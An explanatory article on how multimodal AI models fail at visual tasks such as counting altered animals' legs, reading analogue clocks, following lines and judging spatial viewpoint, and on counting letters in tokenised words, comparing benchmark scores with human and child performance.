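Imagine a test with 95 normal animals and 5 that have an extra leg. Model A recognises each animal and gives the usual number without ever counting. Model B always counts and is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds of picture. Their expected numbers of correct answers are:

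| | 95 normal animals | 5 altered animals | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, which recalls | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Model B, which counts | 90.25 | 4.75 | 95 |

The totals are identical. If the five altered animals were replaced with normal ones, model A would score 100 percent and look better than the model that counts. Withholding the pictures exposes questions a model can answer without an image, but it wouldn't reveal this problem either, because model A needs the picture to recognise the animal.

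Of the 16 models Alzahrani and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate on ordinary pictures, at 96.9 percent, but it scored 47.5 percent on altered ones. The open model Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6 percent on the altered pictures.

Tests can separate recall from counting by reporting scores on ordinary and altered pictures separately, with enough altered pictures to give a stable figure. *CDH-Bench* (2026) does this with matched pairs that cover attributes and relations as well as quantities. When a model gets the ordinary picture right and the altered one wrong, the paper treats prior knowledge overriding the image, rather than a lack of ability, as the best explanation. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a model that can't count but knows how many legs a dog has would produce the same pattern. Failure on the altered picture shows that success on the ordinary one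 is no evidence of counting, but a separate test with unfamiliar objects is needed to show whether the model can count.

Training a model to ignore its expectations can correct its answers on altered pictures but cause new errors on ordinary ones. *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (2026), which uses the same pairs, describes this trade-off.

### Do people also see what they expect?

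One objection is that people make the same mistake, and it's often a sensible one. Suppose the visual evidence favours five legs over four by 1,000 to 1, but only one dog photograph in 100,000 shows a five-legged dog. Multiplying the two makes four legs about 100 times as likely as five. A blurred fifth leg in a real photograph probably belongs to another dog.

Vo and colleagues tested the part of this objection about humans by showing 78 people pictures of normal and altered animals, either for a fraction of a second or for up to two seconds.

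| Viewing time | Correct, normal animals | Correct, altered animals | Usual number given for altered animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 93% | 50% | 34% |
| 0.5 seconds | 99% | 70% | 18% |
| 1 second | 98% | 83% | 14% |
| 2 seconds | 100% | 94% | 5% |

At a glance, people tend to see what they expect, but the effect nearly disappears within two seconds. The comparison somewhat favours people, because each participant saw five altered animals among ten and could learn to look for them, while the models got each picture on its own. In Alzahrani and colleagues' test, people were right on 97.5 percent of altered pictures without a warning and 97.8 percent with one. Those figures are for the majority answer of 25 people, so individuals would have scored lower.

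If the models erred mainly out of sensible caution about rare animals, telling them that some pictures had been altered should have helped a great deal, because it makes altered pictures much more likely. But this warning raised their average only from 49.5 to 53.8 percent, so such caution explains few of their errors.

### Counting letters in words

Language models have a similar problem with text, most famously when asked how many r's are in "strawberry". For a long time, many answered two instead of three. This is partly because of how they receive words. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that software first cuts the text into tokens. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4's software cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives a number for each token, and the number for "berry" doesn't indicate that it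 contains two r's. The model has to learn that from its training text.

A picture of a five-legged dog contains the evidence for the right answer, but tokens don't spell out their letters, so the model has to rely on prior knowledge.

Rabe and colleagues tested how much the lack of spelling information matters by training two versions of a small language model, one of which received information about the letters in each token. That version counted letters correctly 27.4 percent of the time, compared with 12.6 percent for the other. Neither could spell a word backwards, so giving a model access to the letters solves only part of the problem.

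Some models also fail to use what they have learned about spelling. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026), open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters scored close to the 33 percent expected from guessing on letter-counting questions whose answer was one, two or three. Probes could recover information about the count from earlier layers, but a few components in the last layers lowered the probability of the right answer.

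Test-time reasoning can help a model count letters even though it reads text as tokens, because it can first write the word out one letter at a time. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) shows a model spelling out the misspelling "strawberrry" and correctly counting four r's. In the same reasoning, the model wrongly wrote that the normal spelling has two.

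Many models now answer the original strawberry question correctly, but Rabe and colleagues reported in January 2026 that recent models still made mistakes on small variations of it. Some models may therefore have learned the answer to a famous question without learning to count letters in general.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on related tasks in October 2026. When asked for the number of letters in an English word, models without reasoning were right 97.7 percent of the time if the word was a single token, but only 46.2 percent if it took six or more. With reasoning, accuracy fell from 100 to 75 percent. Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, which accounts for some of the decline. But length can't explain why random strings of letters were sometimes easier than English words matched in length. Across the benchmark's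 tasks, 25 of 197 comparisons between words and random strings showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. Larni and colleagues attribute most of this to tokens, which hold about 1.9 characters each in random strings and 3.2 in English words. The hardest task was to copy out the text between two given character positions in a document of several hundred words, which the best model did correctly 6.75 percent of the time.

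Stronger models can count much further, but their limits depend on details that would hardly matter to a person. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that one frontier model counted repeated items in text almost perfectly up to 317, then abruptly began to fail. Another could count a row of a's up to 89 when commas separated them, but only up to 19 when section signs (§) separated them.

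## Reading an analogue clock: a weakness followed over a year

Reading an analogue clock takes several elementary skills in a row, whereas counting an animal's legs takes one. The reader has to find the clock's hands, tell the hour hand from the minute hand, judge the angle of each, and convert the two angles into a time. A mistake at any step gives a wrong answer, and researchers have found that models make mistakes in most of these steps.

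The geometry is simple. At m minutes past h, with angles measured clockwise from 12 and h running from 0 (for 12 o'clock) to 11, the hands stand at

minute hand: θₘ = 6m degrees

hour hand: θₕ = 30h + 0.5m degrees

At 3:30 the minute hand is at 180° and the hour hand is at 105°, halfway between 3 and 4. *It's Time to Get It Right* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this time to show what happens when a model mixes up the hands. The model takes the hand at 180° for an hour hand pointing at 6, and the hand at 105° for a minute hand showing 105 / 6 = 17.5 minutes, so it reads 6:18, almost three hours off.

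A careful reader could catch this mistake, because at 6:18 the hour hand would be at 189°, visibly past the 6, and here it points straight at the 6. *It's About Time* (2021) reports a similar mistake by the specialised clock-reading system it introduced, which read 10:31 as 6:51 on a clock whose hands looked about equally long. People can rule out 6:51 because the hour hand would be close to the 7, and the hand in the picture had only just passed the 6.

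The minute hand also helps with the hour. At 7:58 the hour hand is at 239°, one degree short of the 8, so a reader who misjudges it by two degrees and takes the last numeral it passed will answer 8:58. It's safer to read the minutes first, subtract the distance the hour hand has moved since the full hour, and round:

h = (θₕ − 0.5m) / 30, to the nearest whole number

A reader who knows which hand is which and combines their positions gets the right hour even when misjudging the hour hand by almost 15°. Reading the hour correctly therefore doesn't require very sharp vision.

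### ClockBench

*Lost in Time* (Saxena, Gema and Minervini, 2025), a study by researchers in Edinburgh, measured the weakness in February 2025 by showing seven models 62 clock pictures in six styles. The best model, Gemini 2.0, read 22.6 percent of them exactly, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. OpenAI's o1 had by far the best result on a separate set of calendar questions, answering 80 percent correctly, but it read only 4.8 percent of the clocks.

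In September 2025 the technologist Alek Safar launched a larger test, ClockBench. Safar designed 36 clock faces, with Roman or Arabic numerals, mirrored layouts, colourful backgrounds and other variations, and made five clocks from each. Each of the 180 clocks comes with four questions, for a total of 720. Safar keeps most of the pictures private so they don't end up in training data.

Five people and eleven models from six companies took the first test. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that people read 89.1 percent of the clocks correctly, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3 percent. GPT-5 scored 8.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 5.6 percent. For 61.7 percent of the clocks, no model gave the correct time.

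The models' errors were also much larger. When people were wrong, their median error was three minutes, compared with an hour for the best model and about three hours for the weakest models. Random guessing would also give a median error of three hours, because no answer on a 12-hour dial can be more than six hours off.

Accuracy was 3.2 percent on clocks with Roman numerals and 23.6 percent on clocks with only an hour hand. The second figure is higher partly because Safar allowed larger errors on those clocks.

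The other three questions about each clock required the models to add or subtract an amount of time, turn one of the hands by a given angle, and convert the time to another time zone. When a model had read the clock correctly, it almost always got these right too. This result is based on few clocks, about 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and probably the easier ones. But Roman numerals on the dial don't make it harder to add two hours to 4:20, so the selection matters less. Arithmetic was evidently not the obstacle, but the results don't show which part of the reading went wrong.

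### Scores since the launch

The best scores have risen quickly.

| Listed by | Model | Clocks read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.9% (13.3% as first reported) |
| January 2026 | Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct | 39.4% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 High | 50.6% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 66.7% |
| | People | 90.7% (89.1% as first reported) |

The 39.4 percent figure comes from ClockBench's own leaderboard, and Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* still gave it as the top score in January 2026. The March figure is from Stanford HAI. The latest is from Illingworth's newsletter article *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026), which counts 36 models on the leaderboard.

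Gemini 2.5 Pro has two scores because the scoring method seems to have changed. Safar gave 37 of the 180 clocks an impossible time, and a model is supposed to recognise these as invalid. The launch scores match whole numbers of clocks out of the 143 valid ones (19 of 143 is 13.3 percent), while the later scores match whole numbers out of all 180 (71 of 180 is 39.4 percent). Comparing 13.3 with 66.7 percent therefore slightly exaggerates the improvement. If the later scores include the invalid clocks, a model could earn 20.6 percent by calling every clock invalid. At launch, Grok 4 called 63.3 percent of the clocks invalid and read only 0.7 percent of the valid ones correctly.

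Some of the early rise also came from testing more models. GPT-5 Chat, a version of a model in the first test, later scored 32.8 percent. The best score still rose from 39.4 to 66.7 percent between January and September 2026, too fast to safely base a prediction on any one of these figures.

Other strong models lagged far behind the leader. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.9 percent on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with pictures and diagrams, but 8.9 percent on ClockBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.2 percent on MMMU, within half a point of the best human experts, but 32.2 percent on ClockBench.

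By late 2026 some researchers were using AI models to read clocks for them. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, studied AI image generators, which tend to draw clocks at 10:10 because watches in advertisements nearly always show that time. When the request didn't mention a time, 67 percent of the pictures had all three of their clocks at 10:10. Two AI models read the clocks in all 1,799 pictures without being told the requested time, and Cazzaniga reports that they agreed on 96.0 and 97.3 percent of the dials in the study's two parts. Those figures are much higher than any ClockBench score, but many of the dials showed 10:10, the position most familiar to models, and two readers can agree on a wrong time. A third reader and a person settled the disagreements. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (November 2026) uses GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude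 Opus 5 to read clocks, together with the specialised system from 2021.

### Why some reasoning versions scored lower

On the winter 2025–26 leaderboard, model versions that wrote out more reasoning before answering often did worse than faster versions from the same family.

| Family | Quicker version | Version with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Chat, 32.8% | High, 11.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | Instruct, 39.4% | Thinking, 14.4% |

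Each gap amounts to about 40 clocks, too many to put down to chance. Models from two companies show the same pattern, so an error in one test run probably doesn't explain it. There are several possible causes, but nobody seems to have run the experiment that would distinguish between them.

The versions may differ in how well they see. Companies train Chat and High, or Instruct and Thinking, differently, so each pair is not just one model given less or more time. Training that improves mathematics and programming might not help a model read clocks, and might even make it worse at reading them.

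Technical settings may differ too. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of puzzle games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when the company changed two settings. Those settings affect what a model remembers over a long task, so they would hardly matter for a single question about a clock. Image size could matter more, since shrinking a picture can make thin clock hands harder to see. The programmer Simon Willison notes that developers can now switch off resizing in OpenAI's software.

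Reasoning could also do harm. A model that reasons in text works from its own description of the dial, so if it has misjudged a hand, it reasons from the wrong angle. That would explain why reasoning fails to help, but for the score to fall by two-thirds, the model must also abandon readings it would otherwise have got right. One possible cause is that the test includes invalid clocks. A model that misjudges a hand by 20° and then checks whether the two hands fit together will find a contradiction, and may declare a valid clock impossible. Grok 4's many rejections fit this idea, but there are no published figures on how often GPT-5 High did the same.

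A model can reason at length and still read clocks well, since the leaders in March and September 2026 both ran at high reasoning settings. At launch, changing how much a model was allowed to reason had made little difference.

### Training on more clocks

If models read clocks badly because their training pictures mostly show 10:10, training them on pictures of other times should help. Fu, González and colleagues tested this at the Technical University of Madrid and reported the results in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, which first appeared in May 2025 and was published in *IEEE Internet Computing* that October.

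The researchers began with GPT-4o, which consistently failed to read their computer-drawn clocks. After further training on such clocks, it read new times in the same style fairly accurately. The newer GPT-4.1 could already read these clocks, so the researchers changed the drawings. In one set they distorted the dial, like the melting watches in Salvador Dalí's paintings, and in another they made the hands thinner and added arrowheads. They tested GPT-4.1 on clocks showing 150 random times, before and after training it on 300 more examples from each set.

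| Clocks | Mean error before training | Mean error after training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes | 85% |
| Distorted dial | 23.0 minutes | 13.1 minutes | 43% |
| Altered hands | 62.1 minutes | 48.2 minutes | 22% |

Training helped most with the kinds of clock the model already read well. Thinner hands with arrowheads, which would hardly bother a person, caused more trouble than a distorted dial. According to Stanford HAI, the published version of the study also found that a model trained on 5,000 artificial clock pictures improved on familiar styles but not on real photographs, distorted dials or thinner hands.

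Fu and colleagues traced most of the trouble with altered hands to the model mixing up the hands. GPT-4.1 did this on 45 of the 144 clocks where the cause of the error was clear. Its mean error was 2 hours 48 minutes on those 45 and about 15 minutes on the other 99, so the mix-ups accounted for more than four-fifths of the total error. The model never confused the hands on normal clocks, so it had probably learned to recognise them by thickness.

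Confusion doesn't explain everything, because an error of 15 minutes is still nearly four times the error on normal clocks. To find out whether the new shape made a hand's direction harder to judge, the researchers drew clocks whose only hand was the hour hand and asked which of the 60 tick marks it pointed to. The mean error was 6.5° with the normal hand and 8.1° with the altered one. They considered this difference too small to explain the drop and concluded that trouble with one part of a picture can worsen a model's performance on other parts.

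However, the single-hand test may not be a fair comparison. GPT-4.1 misjudged the hour hand by 2.4° on complete normal clocks, but by 6.5° when the same hand appeared alone. A dial without a minute hand is itself unfamiliar, so the test may have made the normal hand harder to read and hidden part of the difference.

The Madrid group's research centre, IPTC (2026), takes the study as evidence that larger models and more data don't necessarily bring deeper understanding. That is a fair conclusion from these training runs, but they were small and used artificial pictures. Choi and colleagues instead collected 12,483 photographs of clocks, trained three open models on 7,236 of them and tested the models on the rest, which came from different collections. They counted a reading as correct if the hour was right and the minutes were within two.

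| Model | Before training | After training on photographs | After extra training against swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 1.4% | 45.8% | 46.2% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.1% | 34.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.0% | 20.3% | 23.1% |

Training on real photographs helped more than training on a much larger number of artificial images. Qwen2.5-VL reached 16.1 percent after training on 100,000 simple drawings, and only 14.8 percent after training on 100,000 realistic pictures from an image generator. Choi and colleagues suspect that the generator moved the hands too little for a person to notice but enough to make the labels wrong.

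The last column of the table shows the results of an attempt to stop the models from swapping the hands. The researchers trained each model to prefer the correct time over a wrong one. The wrong time was the model's own answer if it had already misread the clock, and otherwise the time produced by swapping the hands, such as 6:18 for 3:30. Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 2.7 points.

One reason for the small gain is that pure swaps were rare by then. Accepting swapped times as correct would have raised the trained Llama model's score only from 45.8 to 48.1 percent, so about 4 percent of its errors were swaps with both hands otherwise read correctly. This is a minimum, because it leaves out answers that swapped the hands and also misjudged one of them. Even so, it is far below the Madrid result, where confusion between the hands accounted for most of the error. The results probably differ because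 Fu and colleagues had changed the feature GPT-4.1 used to tell the hands apart, whereas most clocks in ordinary photographs still have a thick hour hand and a thin minute hand.

### Pointers that stop short of the scale

On most clocks the hour hand is short and ends well inside the ring of numerals, so a reader has to mentally extend it to see where it points. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* (May 2026) tested whether models can do this. Each drawing showed a half-circle with the letters A to S spaced ten degrees apart and a single pointer, whose tip either reached the letters or stopped three-quarters or half of the way there. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to name the letter the pointer was aimed at. The test gave each model 37 angles, five times at each pointer length.

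| Length of pointer | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the letters | 100% | 94% |
| Three-quarters | 51% | 47% |
| Half | 53% | 27% |

Opus 4.7 was never more than 5° off with the full pointer, but it was off by as much as 180° with the half-length pointer. The models could evidently see which letter a line touched but often couldn't tell where a shorter line was pointing.

To test whether long hands would solve the problem, the analysis gave both models ten clock times, five attempts each, with both hands long and thin. Each model got 29 of 50 right. Some of the earlier errors disappeared, but Opus 4.7 now read 3:00 as 12:15 every time, which is exactly what swapping the hands produces. The earlier hour hand had been hard to follow, but its short, thick shape had made it easy to tell from the minute hand.

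The models almost stopped swapping the hands when the hour hand was red, the minute hand was blue and the prompt explained which was which. Sonnet 4.6 got 43 of 50 right and Opus 4.7 got 38. Most of the remaining errors were misread hours, such as 8:45 for 7:45 or 12:40 for 11:40. At 7:45 the hour hand is at 232.5°, closer to the 8 than to the 7, and the models chose the nearest numeral. They could state the correct rule when asked, but they didn't apply it to the picture.

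Adding the rule to the prompt fixed many of these errors but caused a new one. Both models now read 1:15 as 12:15 on all five attempts, apparently going back one numeral too far. Overall accuracy fell from 86 to 82 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and rose from 76 to 80 percent for Opus 4.7. In a smaller trial, Sonnet 4.6 was given more room to reason, told to check its work and warned about a common error. It read three of seven clocks correctly, compared with four of eight without this help.

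Ten clock times drawn in a few styles are too few to estimate how often these models misread clocks in general, and five attempts at the same picture are not independent tests. The strength of the analysis is that changing one feature at a time made one kind of error appear or disappear. The models also repeated identical mistakes, which suggests that their errors were not just random.

### What this means for gauges

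A half-circle with one pointer looks more like a pressure gauge or a speedometer than a clock. With only one needle, a model can't confuse two hands or misapply the rule for reading the hour, so two of the three kinds of error can't occur. The difficulty with short pointers remains, and the errors it causes may be harder to notice on a gauge. A misread clock hand often contradicts the other hand, but a needle read at the wrong end of the scale still gives a normal-looking number.

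There is less direct evidence about real gauges. The Decoder mentions a Chinese study from 2024 in which GPT-4o scored 54.8 percent on dashboard tasks that included clocks and gauges. Photographs add difficulties that drawings don't have. The Llama model that Choi and colleagues trained read 62.7 percent of illustrated clocks correctly, but only 28.0 percent of wristwatches. Wristwatches are small, often curved and covered by reflective glass, and many gauges are behind glass too.

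Anyone who wants a model to read a particular gauge can test it on photographs of that gauge. As with the altered animals, the test needs plenty of abnormal cases, which here are readings from both ends of the scale. These are also the readings an operator most needs to know about.

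## Orientation, position and following a line: models compared with children

Reading a clock requires judging which way a hand points. Finding a way through a maze and telling which block is behind another also depend on direction and position, and small children can do simple versions of both. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared models with children and adults on such tasks. Its test, BabyVision, has 388 questions of 22 types in four groups: distinguishing fine details, following lines and paths, spatial perception, and recognising visual patterns.

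The researchers took the question types from textbooks for children under 12 and standardised tests of visual development. They picked about 100 example pictures and searched the internet for similar ones, finding about 4,000 candidates. To keep language and knowledge out of the test, they discarded pictures that contained much text or relied on cultural background. Annotators wrote a question, an answer and a solution for each remaining picture, and two experts had to agree on the answer and the reasoning. The questions average 26 words. About a third are multiple choice, and the rest require a short answer.

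Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered the whole test and averaged 94.1 percent. The children all came from one school, with 20 in each of four age groups (3, 6, 10 and 12). They took a 20-question version that fitted into a 45-minute lesson.

Each model ran at its highest reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest on the full test, with 49.7 percent, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4 percent. On the short version, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the only model that consistently scored above the three-year-olds, and it scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. Yet Chen and colleagues cite a score of 92.8 percent for Gemini 3 Pro on MMMU, a college-level test.

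Reasoning at length helped a little. The Thinking version of Qwen3-VL 235B scored 22.2 percent and the Instruct version 19.5 percent. On ClockBench, the Thinking version scored 25 points lower than the Instruct version, so whatever lowered its score there doesn't affect every visual task.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the two groups of tasks that concern lines and space.

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
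|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the lines | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 | 8.8 |
| Lines observation | 100 | 83.3 | 55.6 | 0 |
| Maze | 95.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 8.3 |
| Metro map | 91.7 | 58.3 | 41.7 | 5.6 |
| Recognise numbers and letters | 97.8 | 56.5 | 43.5 | 31.9 |
| **All line-following tasks** | 94.6 | 43.4 | 34.9 | 13.7 |
| Unfolded cubes | 77.8 | 41.7 | 37.5 | 8.3 |
| Complete a 3D pattern | 100 | 47.2 | 27.8 | 14.8 |
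| View from another side | 93.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 19.8 |
| Count 3D blocks | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 | 9.1 |
| Paper folding | 95.8 | 50.0 | 45.8 | 5.6 |
| **All spatial tasks** | 94.7 | 53.7 | 35.2 | 12.8 |

### Losing the line at a crossing

In one BabyVision picture, tangled lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro Preview matched the newspaper to the right bin but swapped the other two. In its written reasoning, it described a plausible-sounding route for the cup's line, down the left side and along the bottom. Chen and colleagues attribute the error to the model switching lines at a crossing.

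Small error rates at each crossing compound when a model follows a line. If a model picks the right continuation at each crossing with probability q, and one wrong turn leads to the wrong end, it follows a line through n crossings correctly with probability qⁿ. With ten crossings, a model that is right 90 percent of the time at each one reaches the correct end 35 percent of the time, while a model that is right 99 percent of the time at each one reaches it 90 percent of the time.

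Some of the scores rest on very few questions. The percentages for "lines observation" are consistent with a set of nine questions, so a model able to solve a fifth of such questions would still have about a 13 percent chance of missing them all. But bad luck is unlikely to explain why eight of the twelve models in the main comparison scored zero. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did well on these questions but badly on "connect the lines", so its success on one line-following task did not predict success on the other.

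Chen and colleagues blame a "verbalization bottleneck". They argue that a person follows a curve by eye, while a model turns it into a series of verbal directions and loses whatever words can't express, such as exactly how the line bends at a crossing. This can't be literally true of the model's input, because the language model receives vectors, not a description in words. It is more plausible for the model's written reasoning. Models did comparatively well on patterns that follow a rule that can be put into words, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 both scoring 67.9 percent on "logic patterns". Also, training that raised a small model's overall score did not improve its line-following.

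### Comparing, jumping and tracing

To follow a line, a model must combine evidence from distant parts of a picture. Berman and Deng (2025), in *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, tested three forms of this ability. The first is comparing two images held in memory. The second is saccadic search, named after the quick jumps the eye makes, in which each thing the model finds determines where it must look next. The third is smooth search, in which the model follows a continuous contour. Someone reading a line graph uses the last two when they jump from the legend to the curve of the same colour and then trace it to the right year.

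Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 and o4-mini failed these tests and scored barely above chance on two variants that people find trivial. The NeurIPS 2025 version of *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* reports the same result for models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Some of the models that failed had done well on earlier tests of simple perception, so seeing each part of a picture sharply and connecting the parts seem to be separate abilities. This may help explain why Qwen3.5-27B did much better on BlindTest than on BabyVision, since most BlindTest questions concern a few shapes close together. Berman and Deng go further and conclude that the models lack core visual reasoning. Near-chance scores on two variants are good evidence about those variants but weaker evidence for such a broad conclusion.

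### Whose left?

Questions about left and right add another difficulty, because the answer depends on whose viewpoint the question uses. Suppose a photograph shows a woman standing at a table, with a cup to the left of her in the picture. The cup is on her right if she is facing the camera and on her left if she is facing away.

Imagine the scene from above, with x running towards the right of the picture and y running away from the camera. If the woman faces in the direction (a, b), her right is the direction

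r = (b, −a)

and an object at distance (dₓ, dᵧ) from her is on her right if

dₓb − dᵧa > 0

The cup is at (−40, 0). If she faces the camera, her direction is (0, −1) and the result is (−40)(−1) − 0 = 40, so the cup is on her right. If she turns and the cup stays where it is, the answer can change.

| The woman faces | Her right is towards | The cup is |
|---|---|---|
| The camera | The left of the picture | On her right |
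| Away from the camera | The right of the picture | On her left |
| The right edge of the picture | The camera | Behind her |

A model that always answers from the picture's left and right gets only the second case correct, and one that has learned to swap left and right whenever it sees a person gets only the first. To get all three, a model has to work out which way she is facing and how far away the cup is, then combine the two. Doctors face the same question with scans, and they name sides from the patient's point of view.

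Mentally rotating an object also requires tracking several spatial relations at once. The letter b has its stem on the left and its bowl at the bottom. Rotating it half a turn moves the stem to the right and the bowl to the top, which gives q. A mirror image moves the stem to the right but leaves the bowl at the bottom, which gives d. A system that tracks only which side the stem is on can't tell the rotated letter from the mirrored one.

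Three-dimensional objects have more parts to keep track of, and some of them are hidden. *StateSight* (Lin, 2026) tested this with pictures drawn by a computer program, which also calculated the right answers. The first task shows a flat pattern of six lettered squares that folds into a cube, and asks which face ends up opposite a highlighted one. This is easy when four squares form a straight strip, because the first ends up opposite the third and the second opposite the fourth. When the strip bends, a solver has to follow each fold in turn. The second task is to count the blocks in a tower, including hidden ones that hold up others. The third is to count the connected grey regions in a 10 × 10 grid, where cells that touch only at a corner don't count as connected.

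| Task | Thirty adults | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite faces of a cube | 80.8% | 59.3% | 53.3% |
| Blocks in a tower | 68.8% | 33.3% | 18.7% |
| Connected regions | 64.3% | 28.3% | 7.3% |

The models answered 300 questions of each kind, and the adults answered 20. Lin also asked the models to explain their answers on a smaller set of questions. An automatic check attributed 72 of 116 wrong answers to misreading the picture and 41 to a faulty method. Some explanations gave the rule about corners correctly but then joined or split regions wrongly.

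Models struggle with photographs as well as with unusual material such as drawings of cubes and grids. *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,400 questions about cluttered real scenes, which have 21 objects on average. With four options to choose from, people scored 87.6 percent and the best model, InternVL3.5-72B, scored 54.9 percent. GPT-5-mini scored 54.3 percent. Orientation was one of its better categories, at 60.4 percent, and judging size and scale was its worst, at 44.8 percent. Most of the models tested were small or are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

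### Later BabyVision scores

By July 2026 the best models were close to the adult score on BabyVision. Kimi (2026), Moonshot AI's brand, lists 90.5 percent for Claude Fable 5, 88.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7 percent for its own Kimi K3. These models could write and run Python programs while working on a question. An earlier table from Kimi shows how much Python can matter by comparing the same models with and without it.

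| Model | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.7% | 80.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.8% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.6% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 38.4% |

Without Python, the best of these models scored only about two points higher than Gemini 3 Pro Preview did in the original test. A model that can use Python can enlarge part of a picture, trace a line pixel by pixel, or rotate a shape and compare it with the options, so a high score may be due to programming as much as to sight.

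That hardly matters to someone who only needs the right answer, as long as the model has the tool and uses it. It matters more when a model has to respond at once or has no way to run programs. The July scores don't show how well the newer models do without Python, and they aren't broken down by task, so line-following could still lag behind the rest. BabyVision's questions are public, so training on similar ones may also have raised the scores. On PerceptionBench, Kimi's internal test of basic visual perception, the same three models scored between 57 and 60 percent.

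### What a scene implies

Current models fall much further behind people on a newer test. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes a set of 522 questions about 288 images and 234 video clips. The company built the test with Scale AI and released it that October. The questions cover what happened before a scene or will happen next, physical and spatial relations, people's intentions, and the rules or patterns a scene implies. Models answer in their own words, and an answer scores zero unless it meets every point on a list written by people.

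One question is which way the wind is blowing in a picture of a striped flag. The correct answer is towards the camera. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash had three attempts each, and every time they had the wind blowing across the picture towards the left. As with the woman in profile, the relevant direction is depth, so left and right in the picture don't settle the question.

Other questions depend less on sight. In a picture of a light aircraft in a hangar, the same three models identified the people around it as visitors, but the open access panels show that they are crew preparing it. A model could see the panels and still fail to infer what they imply. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which introduces the test, likewise distinguishes BabyVision, which concerns what is explicitly present in a picture, from the new test, which concerns what the picture implies. A low score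 on the new test is therefore weaker evidence of poor perception than a low score on BabyVision.

The two tests have three models in common.

| | BabyVision, with Python | Sixth Sense, all | Sixth Sense, still images | Sixth Sense, physical and spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1% | 93.1% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not listed | 53.6% | 55.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% | 34.5% | 37.2% | 37.1% |
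| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9% | 30.0% | 28.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7% | 25.5% | 29.1% | 27.4% |

Video doesn't explain the difference, since these models did about as badly on still images. Python may explain part of it. A program can trace a line on a white page, but it is much harder to write one that can tell from a photograph whether a plough's chains are taut. The other part is inference, and the scores don't show how much each contributes.

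Models are improving quickly on this test too. Claude Opus went from 30.5 percent in version 5 to 44.6 percent in version 5.5, and OpenAI's Sol went from 31.2 percent in version 6 to 46.6 percent in version 6.1.

### Are the comparisons with people fair?

The claim that a model sees worse than a six-year-old is the least well supported of BabyVision's main results. It rests on 20 children of that age from one school and on 20 questions, so the 20-point gap amounts to four questions. A different choice of questions could easily have widened or narrowed it. Three-year-olds can't read, so their scores also depend on how an adult explained the task. The comparison with adults is much firmer because it uses 388 questions. Chance accounts for about five points either way in a model's score, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 44 points below the adults.

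Describing a model's ability as an age can also mislead. A model can score 20.5 percent at counting blocks and still pass college exams, a combination not found in any six-year-old. The children's results show that the tasks need no schooling, but not that a model is at some stage of a child's development.

Another objection is that models have to answer in words, while a child can point or draw. Chen and colleagues tested this with a second version of BabyVision, a set of 280 questions in which image generators mark their answers on the picture, for example by circling the odd one out or drawing the route through a maze. The best generator, Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3 percent right on average, GPT-Image-1.5 got 9.8 percent, and Qwen-Image-Edit got 4.8 percent. None of them solved any of the mazes or traced any line correctly in the "connect the lines" task.

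An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the drawings. When people checked one set of 280 from Nano Banana Pro, they agreed with Gemini's verdict on 96 percent and accepted 26.8 percent of the drawings, so the average of 18.3 percent may be somewhat low. Even the higher figure is not evidence that models see well but can't put what they see into words. The drawings can't rule this out, though, because the models that made them are different from those that took the written test. A conclusive test would need the same model to answer the same questions in writing and by drawing.

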